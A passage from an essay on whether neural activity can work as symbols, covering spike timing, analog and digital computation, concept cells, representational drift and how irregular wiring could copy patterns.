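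4. What matters about those spikes is how often they come or exactly when, and both vary by degrees, so the signals are not strings of digits.
5. Neural computation is therefore neither digital nor analog, but a kind of its own.

The fourth step is the one that counts against a symbolic brain. A train of spikes becomes a string of 1s and 0s only when someone cuts time into bins and writes 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without, and the string depends on the bins. If a neuron fires 9 milliseconds and 21 milliseconds after some starting point, 10-millisecond bins that start at 0 give 101, because the spikes fall in the first and third bins. If the bins start at 5 milliseconds instead, the same spikes fall in the first and second, and the string is 110. With 5-millisecond bins that start at 0, it is 010010.

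A computer avoids this ambiguity with a clock that sets when each bin starts and ends for the whole circuit. Neurons have no common clock. Piccinini adds that their synchrony varies in degree, and that the degree seems to affect what the brain does, which would make no sense if being slightly out of step were merely an error.

A regular rhythm in the brain could in principle serve as a clock, with each cycle acting as a time bin. In the 1990s, Gilles Laurent and his colleagues found that odours set off an oscillation of about 20 cycles a second in the locust's brain, and that particular neurons tended to fire on particular cycles depending on the odour. The Brains Blog's *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (2021), also by Piccinini, treats whether some neural signals are digital or nearly so as an open empirical question, since his claim is about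 neural signals in general.

Noise is a weaker objection to treating spikes as digits than it may seem. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski showed that when they injected a steady current into neurons from a rat's cortex, the spike times drifted between trials. When the current fluctuated as natural input does, the same neurons repeated their spikes to within a millisecond. That would be accurate enough for 10-millisecond bins, as long as no spike fell near the edge of a bin. A spike that moved from 9 to 11 milliseconds would cross into the next bin and change 101 into 011.

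But the brain doesn't have to sort such precise spikes into bins, and often it seems not to. The auditory system locates a sound by comparing when signals arrive from the two ears, and people can detect differences of around 10 microseconds. Any bin wide enough to be a plausible digit would lose that information. Panzeri, Ince and colleagues (2014) report in *Reading spike timing without a clock* that the timing of sensory neurons' spikes relative to the stimulus carries substantial information, and that adding up the spikes over longer periods loses or degrades it. They also point out that an experimenter knows exactly when the stimulus began but the neurons receiving the spikes do not, so it is unclear how much of the information those neurons can use.

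In the 1990s, some neuroscientists looked for triplets and quadruplets of spikes that recurred with the same precise spacing. Such patterns might have served as digits, but according to Piccinini, they turned out to be statistical artefacts.

The argument still depends on rate and timing being the properties that matter. Neuroscientists have not settled which aspects of spike trains carry information, and Cariani and Baker (2025) call this arguably the most fundamental unsolved problem in the field. Neurons could therefore use a digital code that nobody has found, but this is fairly unlikely because the leading candidates (rates, intervals between spikes, delays after a stimulus) are all graded.

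### Transistors are continuous too

One reply is that computers aren't strictly digital either. When a transistor switches from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through every value between low and high. If we can ignore this in a computer, perhaps we can ignore the graded properties of neurons too.

The difference lies in what the rest of the circuit does with the intermediate values. In the classic TTL chips of the 1960s, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. Each gate has to produce an output below 0.4 or above 2.4 volts, so a signal can pick up 0.4 volts of noise on its way to the next gate and still be read correctly. That gate then sends out a clean signal, so small errors don't build up. Maley (2017) explains in *Toward Analog Neural Computation* that the system clock also fixes the window in which a voltage counts as 0 or 1, and within limits it doesn't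 matter when the voltage changed.

Whether nerve impulses are digits depends on whether small differences in the signal affect what happens next. In a digital circuit, 4.6 volts and 5 volts have the same effect, but 40 and 45 spikes a second generally have different effects in a nervous system. Spikes do pass part of this test, because the axon renews each spike as it travels, so it arrives at full height. But no comparable process corrects the timing of a slightly late spike.

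The clock may not be essential, since engineers also build digital circuits without one, in which each component signals to the next when its result is ready. But some mechanism still has to determine which digit comes next and hold back the others, and Piccinini finds no evidence that brains have the precise placement, synchronisation and control this requires. He tentatively allows one exception, which is that some neural systems might approximate digital computation at a coarse level when people carry out memorised instructions step by step. Large groups of neurons might also settle into discrete states even though single neurons don't, but he argues that computing digitally with those states would require the same careful organisation.

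Many neural signals are even more clearly non-digital than the firing rate. Most cells in the retina communicate by graded voltages, and only the last cells in the chain convert the result into spikes for the optic nerve. In *Rate vs. timing*, Brette describes the information lost in this conversion as what must be given up to send any signal over a long distance. Some neurons are also joined by gap junctions, direct electrical connections that can carry a continuously varying current in both directions.

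Even spikes are less uniform than textbooks suggest. Maley reviews experiments from the cortex, the cerebellum and the hippocampus in which the exact shape of a spike changed its effect on the receiving neuron. In 2015, Bialowas and colleagues found that a spike also had a larger effect if the sending neuron had been closer to its threshold beforehand. That neuron's synapses were also less likely to fail (a spike sometimes arrives at a synapse and releases no transmitter). Two spikes that McCulloch and Pitts would both have written as "true" can therefore have different effects.

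These effects occur in some neurons but not necessarily all, so they are weaker evidence about the whole brain than rate and timing are. Maley goes too far when he concludes from them that virtually nothing about neural signalling is discrete in an interesting way. The spike itself is discrete, which is why Piccinini and Bahar refuse to call it a continuous signal.

### Logic inside a single neuron

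McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as one switch that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites collect input for the cell body, but they can also produce their own electrical pulses. In 2020, Albert Gidon and colleagues reported a new kind of pulse in human neurons that is directly relevant to the XOR problem.

The recordings were among the first from inside the dendrites of human cortical neurons, according to Fişek and Häusser (2020) in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*. The tissue came from patients having surgery for epilepsy or brain tumours. Gidon's team found pulses carried by calcium that were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and shrank as the input grew stronger, which is the reverse of how a neuron usually behaves. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the corresponding neurons in rats lack this kind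 of pulse.

The team put the pulses into a detailed computer model of a neuron and found that a dendrite could compute XOR, responding to either of two inputs but not to both at once. A single branch of one cell could thus compute a function that takes two layers of McCulloch–Pitts units. Other dendrites in the model worked roughly as AND gates, and the cell body roughly as an OR gate. The team observed the unusual pulses in recordings, but the XOR response came from the model.

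Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, tested in simulations whether the effect would survive more natural input. They took their description of the pulse from Gidon's work. In it, the current that drives the pulse is scaled by a factor K, which depends on how far the dendrite's voltage is above the threshold of −36 millivolts. With a resting voltage of −75 millivolts, the formula comes to

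K = e^(−x / 11.7)

where x is the number of millivolts above threshold. At the threshold K is 1. It falls to about 0.43 at 10 millivolts above and to 0.18 at 20.

Li and colleagues then gave the model neuron two groups of synapses, each synapse firing at random about 20 times a second. Either group alone made the dendrite produce pulses, but both together held its voltage on a high plateau, where the pulses disappeared. This worked in models of three differently shaped human neurons, and it made little difference whether the synapses sat on one branch or several. It failed when all the synapses fired at the same instant.

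These results don't make the neuron a digital logic gate. The dendrite detects whether its total input is moderate, which matches XOR only if each input has about the right strength. In the simulations, strengthening the input from a single group eventually silenced the dendrite too, whereas a real XOR gate gives the same answer for any input that counts as 1. Li and colleagues say that they call the inputs 0 and 1 for analysis, and that real synaptic input need not be binary. Timing also weakens the comparison, because the response depends on input that is spread out in time, and synchronous input destroys it.

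Because of its dendrites, one neuron can compute much more than McCulloch and Pitts thought. A symbolic brain might therefore need fewer cells than their model implies, but something in it would still have to serve as digits.

### Analog, or a third kind?

If spikes aren't digits, the brain might be an analog computer. Engineers used analog computers widely before digital computers replaced them. The philosopher Corey Maley thinks the brain probably is an analog computer, and that people resist the idea because they misunderstand what "analog" means.

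Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, illustrates the difference between digital and analog computers with how each would store the number 86. A digital computer would use the string 01010110, with perhaps 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. An electronic analog computer could use 86 volts. A larger number therefore means a larger voltage in the analog computer, but not in the digital one, where the voltages only distinguish the 1s from the 0s.

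Maley (2018), in *Analog Computation in Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, argues that analog representation doesn't have to be continuous. A watch whose second hand moves in ticks is still analog, because the hand turns further as more time passes. Analog computers also used switches to produce sudden jumps in voltage. So a firing rate can be analog even though spikes are separate events.

Maley's favourite neural example is a moth that bats hunt by echolocation. The louder the bat's call, the faster certain neurons in the moth's ear fire. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it flies erratically or folds its wings and drops. This counts as analog computation on Maley's definition because the firing rate rises with the loudness and the moth's nervous system uses the rate to choose what to do.

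Piccinini and Bahar define analog computation by its continuous signals, so they reach a different conclusion about the same moth. Much of the disagreement is about what "analog" means. Piccinini has written that, given Maley's definition, he agrees with Maley's main conclusion. A commenter on the Brains Blog's *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2011) objected that a draft of the paper had ignored older ideas of analog computing based on resemblance. Piccinini answered that he had no problem with the claim that brains process "analog models".

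Maley disagrees with Piccinini and Bahar about what counts as computation. For Maley, a computer must manipulate representations by means of the physical property that does the representing. Piccinini and Bahar require only that a system process its states by rules sensitive to differences between their parts, whether or not the states represent anything. Maley finds this broad definition somewhat ad hoc because the brain seems to be the only thing it adds, since everyone already counted analog computers as computers. Piccinini and Bahar think that neural computation needs its own mathematical theory and that the existing theory of analog machines is inadequate for it.

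Maley's view fits neurons like the moth's very well, but it is harder to apply to many others. A typical cell in the visual cortex fires fastest for an edge at one angle and more slowly as the edge tilts either way. Maley's definition requires the rate to rise steadily with the angle, but in this cell a rate of 20 spikes a second could mean a tilt to the left or to the right. One could instead look for the analog quantity in a group of cells, for instance in which part of the group is most active. Maley suggests something similar for the brain's maps of space and of the visual field, though he calls the extension to larger groups of neurons somewhat speculative.

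## Whether a pattern of activity keeps a fixed meaning

A symbol, such as "dog" in the rewriting machine, has to mean the same thing wherever and whenever it occurs. We can ask whether a brain's activity for a friend changes with the situation she appears in, and whether it changes over a month. Most of the evidence from people is about the first question and most of the evidence from mice is about the second, so the two sets of evidence conflict less than they first seem to.

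### Cells that respond to one person

Surgeons sometimes place fine electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. For a week or so, researchers can record single neurons while the patient looks at pictures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported recordings of 993 units in eight such patients. (A unit is one neuron, or a few neighbouring neurons whose signals researchers can't separate.) The units were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for remembering events. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to very different pictures of the same person or thing.

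The most famous of these cells fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other people and places, according to *Toward Reflective Spiking Neural Networks Exploiting Memristive Devices*. Some of these neurons, which neuroscientists call concept cells, also respond to names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a later report of a neuron that fired for pictures of Saddam Hussein, his written name, and his name spoken by a computer. A photograph and a written name look nothing alike, so the cell's response can't depend on a shared visual feature.

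Concept cells do not respond as consistently to a single concept as their name suggests. A recent sleep study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 of them also responded to the written name. A neuron for Oprah Winfrey also responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that the Aniston cell responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow but did not fire for a picture of Aniston next to Brad Pitt. If the cell's firing simply meant "Jennifer Aniston", it should have fired for that picture.

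The symbol may be a group of neurons rather than a single cell. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes each concept cell as a member of an assembly of neurons that tend to fire together. A face or a name activates part of the assembly, which then activates the rest. The assembly could therefore have a stable meaning even though individual members sometimes respond to the wrong thing or fail to respond.

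In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested whether context changes these responses. Nine patients learned short stories, two about each of two familiar people. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas, runs into Jackie Chan and gets a compliment on his shirt. In a few sessions, the stories shared a place instead of a person. The patients later retold each story from memory.

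Of 737 units, 33 responded to one of the people or places. One of these neurons fired about 25 times a second when an Argentinian television host appeared, compared with about 5 at rest, and it responded equally in both stories about him. Only one of the 33 responded differently to the two stories. The team could analyse 22 of the 33 while the patients retold the stories. Of these, 16 responded again, and none responded differently for the two stories. A decoder that used every unit in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

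This is good evidence that the response to a person can stay the same from one story to another, which is what a symbol requires. But the sessions averaged only about 35 units each. The patients remembered which story was which, so something in their brains must have distinguished the stories. Rey and colleagues suggest that the assemblies for a person and a place are active together, and that neither changes. In rats and monkeys, by contrast, neurons in the hippocampus commonly change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes.

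Human neurons may also shift what they represent if the change in situation is large enough. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) report in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that neurons in this region shift what they represent between a spatial task and a memory task. Switching between two stories about Jackie Chan is a much smaller change than switching tasks, although the neurons Rey recorded mostly kept their preferences between viewing pictures and learning stories.

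### Neurons tuned to number

Numbers are a useful test because the number four can appear as four dots or as the numeral 4. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* reviews neurons in people, monkeys and birds that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. A neuron that prefers four also responds somewhat to three and five, and neurons that prefer larger numbers respond to a wider range. The response of one such neuron is therefore a poor candidate for an exact symbol for "four".

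Diester and Nieder (2007), in *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*, taught two macaques to match numerals with dots, so that "4" went with four dots. Afterwards, many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded to a numeral according to the number it stood for. Such neurons were rare in the parietal cortex, further back.

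In 2018, Esther Kutter, Andreas Nieder and their colleagues recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobes of nine patients doing simple sums. One group of neurons responded to particular numbers of dots, and a separate, much smaller group responded to particular numerals. Brain imaging results are mixed. *Nonsymbolic Numerosity Maps at the Occipitotemporal Cortex Respond to Symbolic Numbers*, a study of seven people, found that only one of several areas that respond to the number of dots also responded to numerals.

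The monkeys had neurons that responded alike to a sign and a quantity, while the patients had separate neurons for each format, at least in the region where the electrodes were. This counts against the simplest symbolic account, in which every way of presenting four activates the same symbol. A brain could still use symbols by having one for the numeral and another for the quantity and connecting them.

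### Neurons that respond to combinations

The firing of many neurons depends on several variables together, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Mattia Rigotti and his colleagues studied it in 2013 using recordings of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in a row and then had to either recognise or reproduce the sequence. Many neurons responded to combinations of picture, order and task.

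Here are three made-up neurons, with their firing rates in spikes per second.

| Picture and task | Neuron A | Neuron B | A + B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, recognise | 5 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Dog, recognise | 25 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Cat, reproduce | 20 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Dog, reproduce | 40 | 25 | 65 | 5 |

Neurons A and B both fire faster for the dog than for the cat, but the task of reproducing the sequence speeds A up and slows B down, so neither has a fixed rate for "dog". These effects cancel when the two rates are added, and the sum is 65 for the dog and 25 for the cat in either task. A neuron that added A and B would therefore have a stable signal for "dog". In the space of population activity, the sum is a direction along which activity depends on the picture but not on the task.

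Neuron C is a bigger problem because it fires quickly for the dog in the recognition task and for the cat in the other, so the effects of picture and task aren't simply additive. If a receiving neuron learned during the recognition task to respond to 25 spikes from C as "dog", it would respond to the cat the same way in the other task.

Rigotti's team argued that neurons like C are useful. There are 16 ways to sort the four situations in the table into "respond" and "don't respond". A receiving neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of A and B can produce 14 of them. The other two are "exclusive or" and its opposite, which a single McCulloch–Pitts unit can't compute either. With C as a third input, the receiving neuron can produce all 16. The team also found that this non-additive mixing was weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied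 on it.

Mixed selectivity is therefore strong evidence against each neuron standing for one thing, but much weaker evidence against symbols made of many neurons. The activity of a group of neurons can have an additive part that keeps a stable meaning across tasks and a non-additive part that differs between tasks.

Context can change which neurons are active as well as how fast they fire. In *Dynamic Social Adaptation of Motion-Related Neurons in Primate Parietal Cortex*, 57 neurons responded selectively to a monkey's own right-side movements. When the monkey moved to a position where it was in conflict with another monkey, only 23 of the 57 remained selective for those same movements, while some other neurons became selective for them.

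### Skarda and Freeman's rabbits

In *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, Skarda and Freeman (1987) used a study of smell to argue that the brain doesn't work with symbols. They recorded from the olfactory bulb, where signals from the nose first enter the brain, in five rabbits. A grid of 64 electrodes covered about a fifth of the bulb's surface. Thirsty rabbits learned to lick in response to one odour, which came two seconds before water, and only sniffed at another that was followed by nothing.

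When a rabbit inhaled a familiar odour, the electrical activity across the whole olfactory bulb rose and fell together. Researchers could identify the odour from the strength of this wave at each of the 64 electrodes, but not from the wave's shape. The strengths formed a pattern that looked like a contour map. Using these maps, researchers identified the odour far better than chance in the four rabbits that had learned to tell the odours apart, but failed in the fifth, which hadn't learned.

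The maps stayed the same as long as the training did not change. When the experimenters introduced a new odour or stopped rewarding an old one, the entire set seemed to change. Freeman (1991), in *The Physiology of Perception*, shows the map that sawdust produced in a rabbit that had learned to recognise it. After the rabbit learned to recognise banana, sawdust produced a different map. Freeman concluded that experience affects activity in the bulb more than the odour itself does.

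Skarda and Freeman concluded more broadly that they could explain recognition without mentioning symbols. In their model, a familiar odour pushes the bulb into a characteristic pattern, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it lands in, and the brain does not search a memory store, follow written rules or match the odour against a fixed copy. A commentator asked how the rest of the brain could then identify a familiar smell. They replied that networks, unlike symbolic processing, don't need fixed states, but they admitted that they did not yet know how the brain identified the smell.

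The size of the change matters here. Skarda and Freeman put it at 7% of the variation that occurred between sessions anyway when the training stayed the same, and they called this relatively small. The maps were also as closely related to what the rabbit did as to what it smelled. A map that changes when an odour stops predicting water may therefore represent the odour together with its significance, in which case it should change. (That explanation fits the sawdust rabbit less well, since the new lesson was about banana.)

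Barnden (1987) argued in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism* that findings about the olfactory bulb do very little to weaken the case for symbols, because its supporters had usually assumed that early stages of perception work by special mechanisms. He also argued that the maps could themselves be symbols, or that later areas could extract a symbol from whatever part of the map stays constant. He added that symbols might be a little fuzzy, as long as the brain can combine, compare and associate them. His second point seems logically right to me, and the 7% figure makes it more plausible, because a neuron that recognised the old sawdust map might well have recognised the new one.

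Later studies recorded individual neurons in the bulb. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports relatively stable responses over months, but Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, found more change. They trained a decoder to distinguish two similar odours using a mouse's neural activity. It was right 71% of the time on the same day but only 56% six days later, compared with 50% for guessing.

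### Representational drift

Neuroscientists call this kind of gradual change representational drift when the animal's behaviour stays the same. In a 2017 study, Laura Driscoll and her colleagues followed several hundred neurons in the parietal cortex of mice for a month while the mice ran a virtual-reality maze. According to *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research*, the link between the neurons' activity and the maze was mostly stable within a day but reorganised substantially over weeks. Different neurons came to signal the mouse's location and the type of trial. The population kept similar statistical properties, and the information in it remained stable for over a week.

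*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues, 2020) reports even larger changes in the piriform cortex, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb and which many researchers had thought determines the identity of a smell. The researchers followed 379 units in six mice for 32 days. Only 2.8% responded stably to the set of odours throughout. The strength of the responses accounted for 94% of the variation in their later strength within a single day, 52% after eight days and only 8% after 32 days. A decoder trained on the first day's responses performed close to chance by the last day.

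The team also measured drift as the angle between responses to the same odour at different times, treating each response as an arrow from the origin of the population space. An angle of 0 degrees means the same neurons respond in the same proportions, and 90 degrees means the two responses are unrelated. The arrows turned by about 1.3 degrees a day, after allowing for ordinary variation between trials.

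Five mice received a shock along with one odour. They kept trying to escape from that odour for the rest of the experiment, even though their neural responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to neutral odours.

The drift is unlikely to have come from the electrodes moving and picking up different neurons. The shapes of the recorded spikes hardly changed, and a further experiment found that responses to odours the mice smelled every day drifted by about 0.4 degrees a day, while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted by 0.9. Both figures came from the same neurons in the same sessions, so a moving electrode would have affected both. When the daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as responses to the others.

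Drift varies in strength. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) cites work on the mouse visual cortex in which responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural films changed considerably. Little is known about drift in human concept cells, because patients like Rey's keep their electrodes for only seven to ten days. In the sleep study, some cells responded to the same picture and name in the evening and the next morning, but one night is too short to reveal changes that take weeks.

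### What causes drift

Some apparent drift comes from the animal's behaviour. Running and arousal affect neurons throughout the brain, so a mouse that grows calmer over several sessions will show changes in neural activity largely unrelated to what it sees. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found such changes even in areas whose neurons had no reliable response to the images on the screen. This can't easily explain the piriform results, because a mouse that had grown calmer would be calmer with both familiar and unfamiliar odours.

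Schoonover and colleagues suspect that learning causes the drift. If the piriform cortex constantly adjusts its synapses to new smells, including those of the home cage, each adjustment would slightly alter its responses to old ones. Repeated exposure to an odour would then refresh the response before other learning had overwritten much of it, which fits the finding that responses to familiar odours drift more slowly.

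Zheng and colleagues propose a different mechanism for the bulb. In their computer model, inhibitory connections grow stronger between cells that are active together. When every inhibitory cell could connect to every output cell, the responses to a pair of odours moved closer together or further apart but stayed in the same plane of the population space. When each inhibitory cell could reach only nearby output cells, as in a real bulb, some neighbourhoods became more inhibited than others and the whole plane rotated. Drift in the piriform cortex depends on how often mice smell the odours, but drift in the bulb didn't seem to, so the two areas probably drift for partly different reasons.

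New neurons may also contribute, because a rodent's olfactory bulb gains inhibitory cells throughout life. *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* models how this could produce drift later in the olfactory pathway. Reviewers asked whether the model replaces these cells much too quickly, and pointed to evidence that the connections it treats as random have some structure.

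### From drift to "no symbols"

Some writers see drift as evidence against fixed representations. *Wider Than the Sky*, for example, uses the piriform cortex to argue against the idea that the brain maps the world. An argument from drift against symbols would go like this:

1. A symbol must keep its meaning over time.
2. The neurons that respond to a given thing change over weeks.
3. Neural responses are therefore not symbols.

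The conclusion doesn't follow, because a symbol's meaning does not depend on its physical form. A computer's operating system can move a running program's data to another part of memory, and the program keeps working because the system updates its record of where the data are. Similarly, a pattern of activity could change its form and keep its meaning, as long as the neurons receiving it changed too. The brain might do this in at least three ways.

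The first is that drift may mostly affect differences that the receiving neurons don't respond to. If neuron A in the table above gained 10 spikes a second and neuron B lost 10, both would have drifted, but their sum would still be 65 for the dog. This can't fully explain the drift in the piriform cortex, because Schoonover's decoder still failed after a month even though it could use whichever combination of neurons was most informative. Training it on several earlier days didn't help.

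Alternatively, the patterns may keep their geometry, meaning the distances and angles between them. Suppose lemon produces rates of (30, 10) in two neurons and mint produces (10, 30). A month later, lemon produces (10, 30) and mint (30, 10). The distance between them is still about 28, so the geometry is intact, but a receiving neuron that hadn't changed would mistake each odour for the other. Geometry helps only if there are other odours to compare. If orange is always close to lemon and far from petrol, the brain could in principle use the distances alone to work out which pattern is petrol.

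The evidence on geometry is mixed. Zheng and colleagues analysed existing recordings from mice that had smelled eight mixtures of two odours in different proportions. The responses drifted over nine days but largely kept their order, from the mixture with the least of one odour to the one with the most. Schoonover and colleagues found that the geometry in the piriform cortex changed gradually along with everything else, but their odours were very dissimilar.

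Recording too few neurons can also make an intact geometry look distorted. Suppose three neurons respond to lemon with (10, 0, 0) and to mint with (0, 10, 0), so the two patterns are about 14 apart. If the whole arrangement rotates so that lemon moves to (0, 0, 10) and mint stays where it is, the distance doesn't change. But an experimenter who recorded only the first two neurons would see it shrink from 14 to 10. Schoonover's team recorded about 63 units per mouse, a tiny sample of the piriform cortex, so their result doesn't rule out a more stable geometry in the full population.

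The remaining possibility is that the receiving neurons adjust as the patterns drift. The drift is slow, about a degree a day, and each encounter with an odour gives the neurons a chance to adjust. *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation* cites cases in which learning changed how much an animal depended on a brain area without changing the area's activity, which suggests that the receiving areas had changed instead. But every group of neurons that used the pattern would have to adjust separately, including for things the animal rarely meets, whereas a computer updates only one record when it moves data.

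Mice may also be able to recognise an odour without the piriform cortex. The olfactory bulb sends signals to several other areas, including part of the amygdala, and those areas could have kept the shocked mice afraid. In that case, the piriform results would show only that one area lacks stable symbols for odours, and other areas might still have them.

Drift is a problem for the strict version of the theory. Newell and Simon required expressions to stay the same until something explicitly changes them, and a pattern that turns by a degree a day doesn't meet that condition. But the odour responses occur when the animal smells something and aren't themselves stored expressions. Whatever lets the brain produce them again lies in its synapses or perhaps inside its cells. A symbolic theorist could accept drift if each pattern kept its meaning throughout a train of thought and the brain updated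 its long-term connections to match.

### How to tell whether a pattern has lost its identity

To show that a pattern had lost its meaning, researchers would have to test how the receiving neurons respond to it. Suppose a mouse learns to go left when it smells lemon and right when it smells mint. The experimenters record the lemon pattern on day 1 and again on day 30. On day 30 they also use light to recreate both lemon patterns with no odour present, activating the same neurons at the same rates.

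| What the mouse does on day 30 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Goes left for both lemon patterns | The drift affected only differences that the receiving neurons ignore |
| Goes left for the new pattern but not the old one | The receiving neurons have adjusted, and the symbol has changed its form but kept its meaning |
| Goes left for neither | The mouse doesn't use this area to identify lemon, or the experimenters failed to recreate the pattern |
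| Goes left for the new pattern in one room and right in another, but left for real lemon in both | The same pattern means different things in different contexts |

Only the last result would be strong evidence against the pattern being a symbol, because the receiving neurons can't slowly adjust in the time it takes to carry a mouse to the next room. Even then, the experimenters would need to check that they hadn't left out neurons that normally signal the room, since the full pattern might have a stable meaning that the recreated part lacks.

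Recording alone could provide weaker evidence. The experimenters would record simultaneously from the piriform cortex and the areas it sends signals to, and check whether those areas still distinguished lemon from mint on day 30. They could also let a decoder adjust a little each day, using only as much feedback as the mouse gets. If the mouse still recognised lemon but no such decoder could, even with a large sample of neurons, it would be hard to argue that the pattern in the piriform cortex was a symbol for lemon.

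## Copying symbols through irregular wiring

The rewriting machine ends up with "dog" in both box 1 and box 15. It must also be able to put any word in any box, since "man bites dog" puts the same two nouns in the opposite places. A brain with only one group of neurons for "dog" would have nowhere to put the second "dog", even if that group reliably kept its meaning.

As *Dynamically Partitionable Autoassociative Networks as a Solution to the Neural Binding Problem* explains, a computer copies a symbol by transferring each bit of one memory register to the matching bit of another. If the first register holds 0110, the first wire carries the 0, the second carries a 1, and so on. The same wires can copy any pattern, including patterns the machine has never held. If someone shuffled the wires, 0110 might arrive as 1010, which could be the code for a different word.

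The connections between two areas of the cortex look irregular. Each axon branches and reaches many neurons, and neuroscientists have found nothing like a dedicated connection from each neuron in one area to a counterpart in another. In the mid-1990s, two writers treated copying symbols as a weak point of symbolic theories.

### Two arguments against copying

Robinson (1995), in *Brain symbols and computationalist explanation*, notes that standard models of computation need multiple inscriptions, or tokens, of a symbol with the same content. Computers meet conditions that make it easy to see how they provide these tokens, but Robinson finds no reason to think that brains meet the same conditions. Someone who wants to explain thinking as computation must therefore show either how a brain could produce such tokens or how to compute without them.

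Robinson argues that both options involve explaining a complicated task that itself looks a lot like thinking. Explaining that task by more symbol manipulation is circular or starts a regress. If some other principle explains it, that principle might also explain most of cognition, leaving little for symbols to explain.

This argument puts the burden of proof on the symbolic theorist, but it doesn't show that brains can't copy symbols. The regress also depends on copying being a sophisticated task. In a computer, a simple bundle of wires can copy a symbol without recognising it. If neurons had an equally simple way to make copies, the regress would not arise.

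Harpaz (1996), in *The Neurons In The Brain Cannot Implement Symbolic Systems*, makes the stronger claim that neurons have no way to do it at all. The record on Cogprints, an online archive for cognitive science, lists the work as an unpublished preprint that nobody refereed. It is still worth examining, because it turns a vague sense that brains are too messy for symbols into an argument that one can check. The argument runs like this:

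1. A symbol system has to create tokens and move them around quickly, so in a brain the tokens must be patterns of activity.
2. A pattern of activity can't travel as an object does. Moving it means that one group of neurons evokes a pattern in another group.
3. The pattern that appears depends on the connections between individual neurons, and in the cortex nothing specifies these. Only the connections between whole populations are well defined.
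4. A route that happens to copy one token correctly will therefore not copy the next one.
5. Learning doesn't solve the problem, and neither does treating larger groups of neurons as the units.
6. Neurons therefore cannot implement symbol tokens.

The claim that tokens must be patterns of activity is reasonable. Synapses can hold information, but they stay in place, so a brain would have to turn their contents into activity before using them elsewhere. Moving a pattern does mean evoking another one, but this is also true in a computer, where the original voltages stay in the first register.

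The argument wrongly assumes that a copy must have the same form as the original. A token can change form and keep its meaning if whatever reads it responds accordingly, as might happen with drifting odour patterns. Even the shuffled wires would preserve the meaning if 0110 always arrived as 1010 and everything that read the second register treated 1010 as "dog".

So a route between two groups of neurons has to turn different words into reliably different patterns, but it doesn't have to reproduce the original pattern. The neurons that read the new patterns then have to respond to them correctly. Irregular wiring is surprisingly good at keeping the patterns different, but getting the correct responses is much harder.

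### Random connections keep patterns apart

A fly's sense of smell depends on irregular wiring, as Papadimitriou and Vempala (2019) describe in *Random Projection in the Brain and Computation with Assemblies of Neurons*. A fly has about 50 kinds of smell receptor, so an odour begins as a list of 50 activity levels. These signals pass through sparse and apparently random connections to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells, a step computer scientists call random projection. The Kenyon cells excite an inhibitory neuron, which silences all but roughly the 100 most active of them. Papadimitriou and Vempala call this second step a cap.

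A made-up example shows why this works. Suppose 100 neurons in one area are active and together stand for "dog". Another area has 10,000 neurons, and each active neuron has a 1% chance of connecting to each of them. A target neuron therefore receives one input on average, but chance gives some of them more. The expected number of targets with exactly j inputs is

10,000 × C(100, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ

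where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of 100.

| Inputs from the "dog" neurons | Expected number of target neurons |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,660 |
| 1 | 3,697 |
| 2 | 1,849 |
| 3 | 610 |
| 4 | 149 |
| 5 or more | 34 |

A little over 180 targets get four inputs or more. If inhibition lets only the top 100 fire, all 34 with at least five inputs will fire, along with 66 of those with four, perhaps the ones whose synapses happen to be slightly stronger. As long as the connections stay the same, "dog" will activate the same 100 neurons next time.

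Suppose that 100 entirely different neurons stand for "man". They also evoke 100 winners out of 10,000, and the two sets of winners will share only about one neuron by chance. The same connections therefore carry "dog" and "man" to different patterns without being designed to, and they will do the same for almost any other word. This contradicts the claim that a route that works for one token will fail for the next.

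Related patterns stay somewhat related. Papadimitriou and Vempala proved that if two inputs share a fraction α of their active neurons, and k out of n targets can fire, the shared fraction of the winners is about

(k / n)^((1 − α) / (1 + α))

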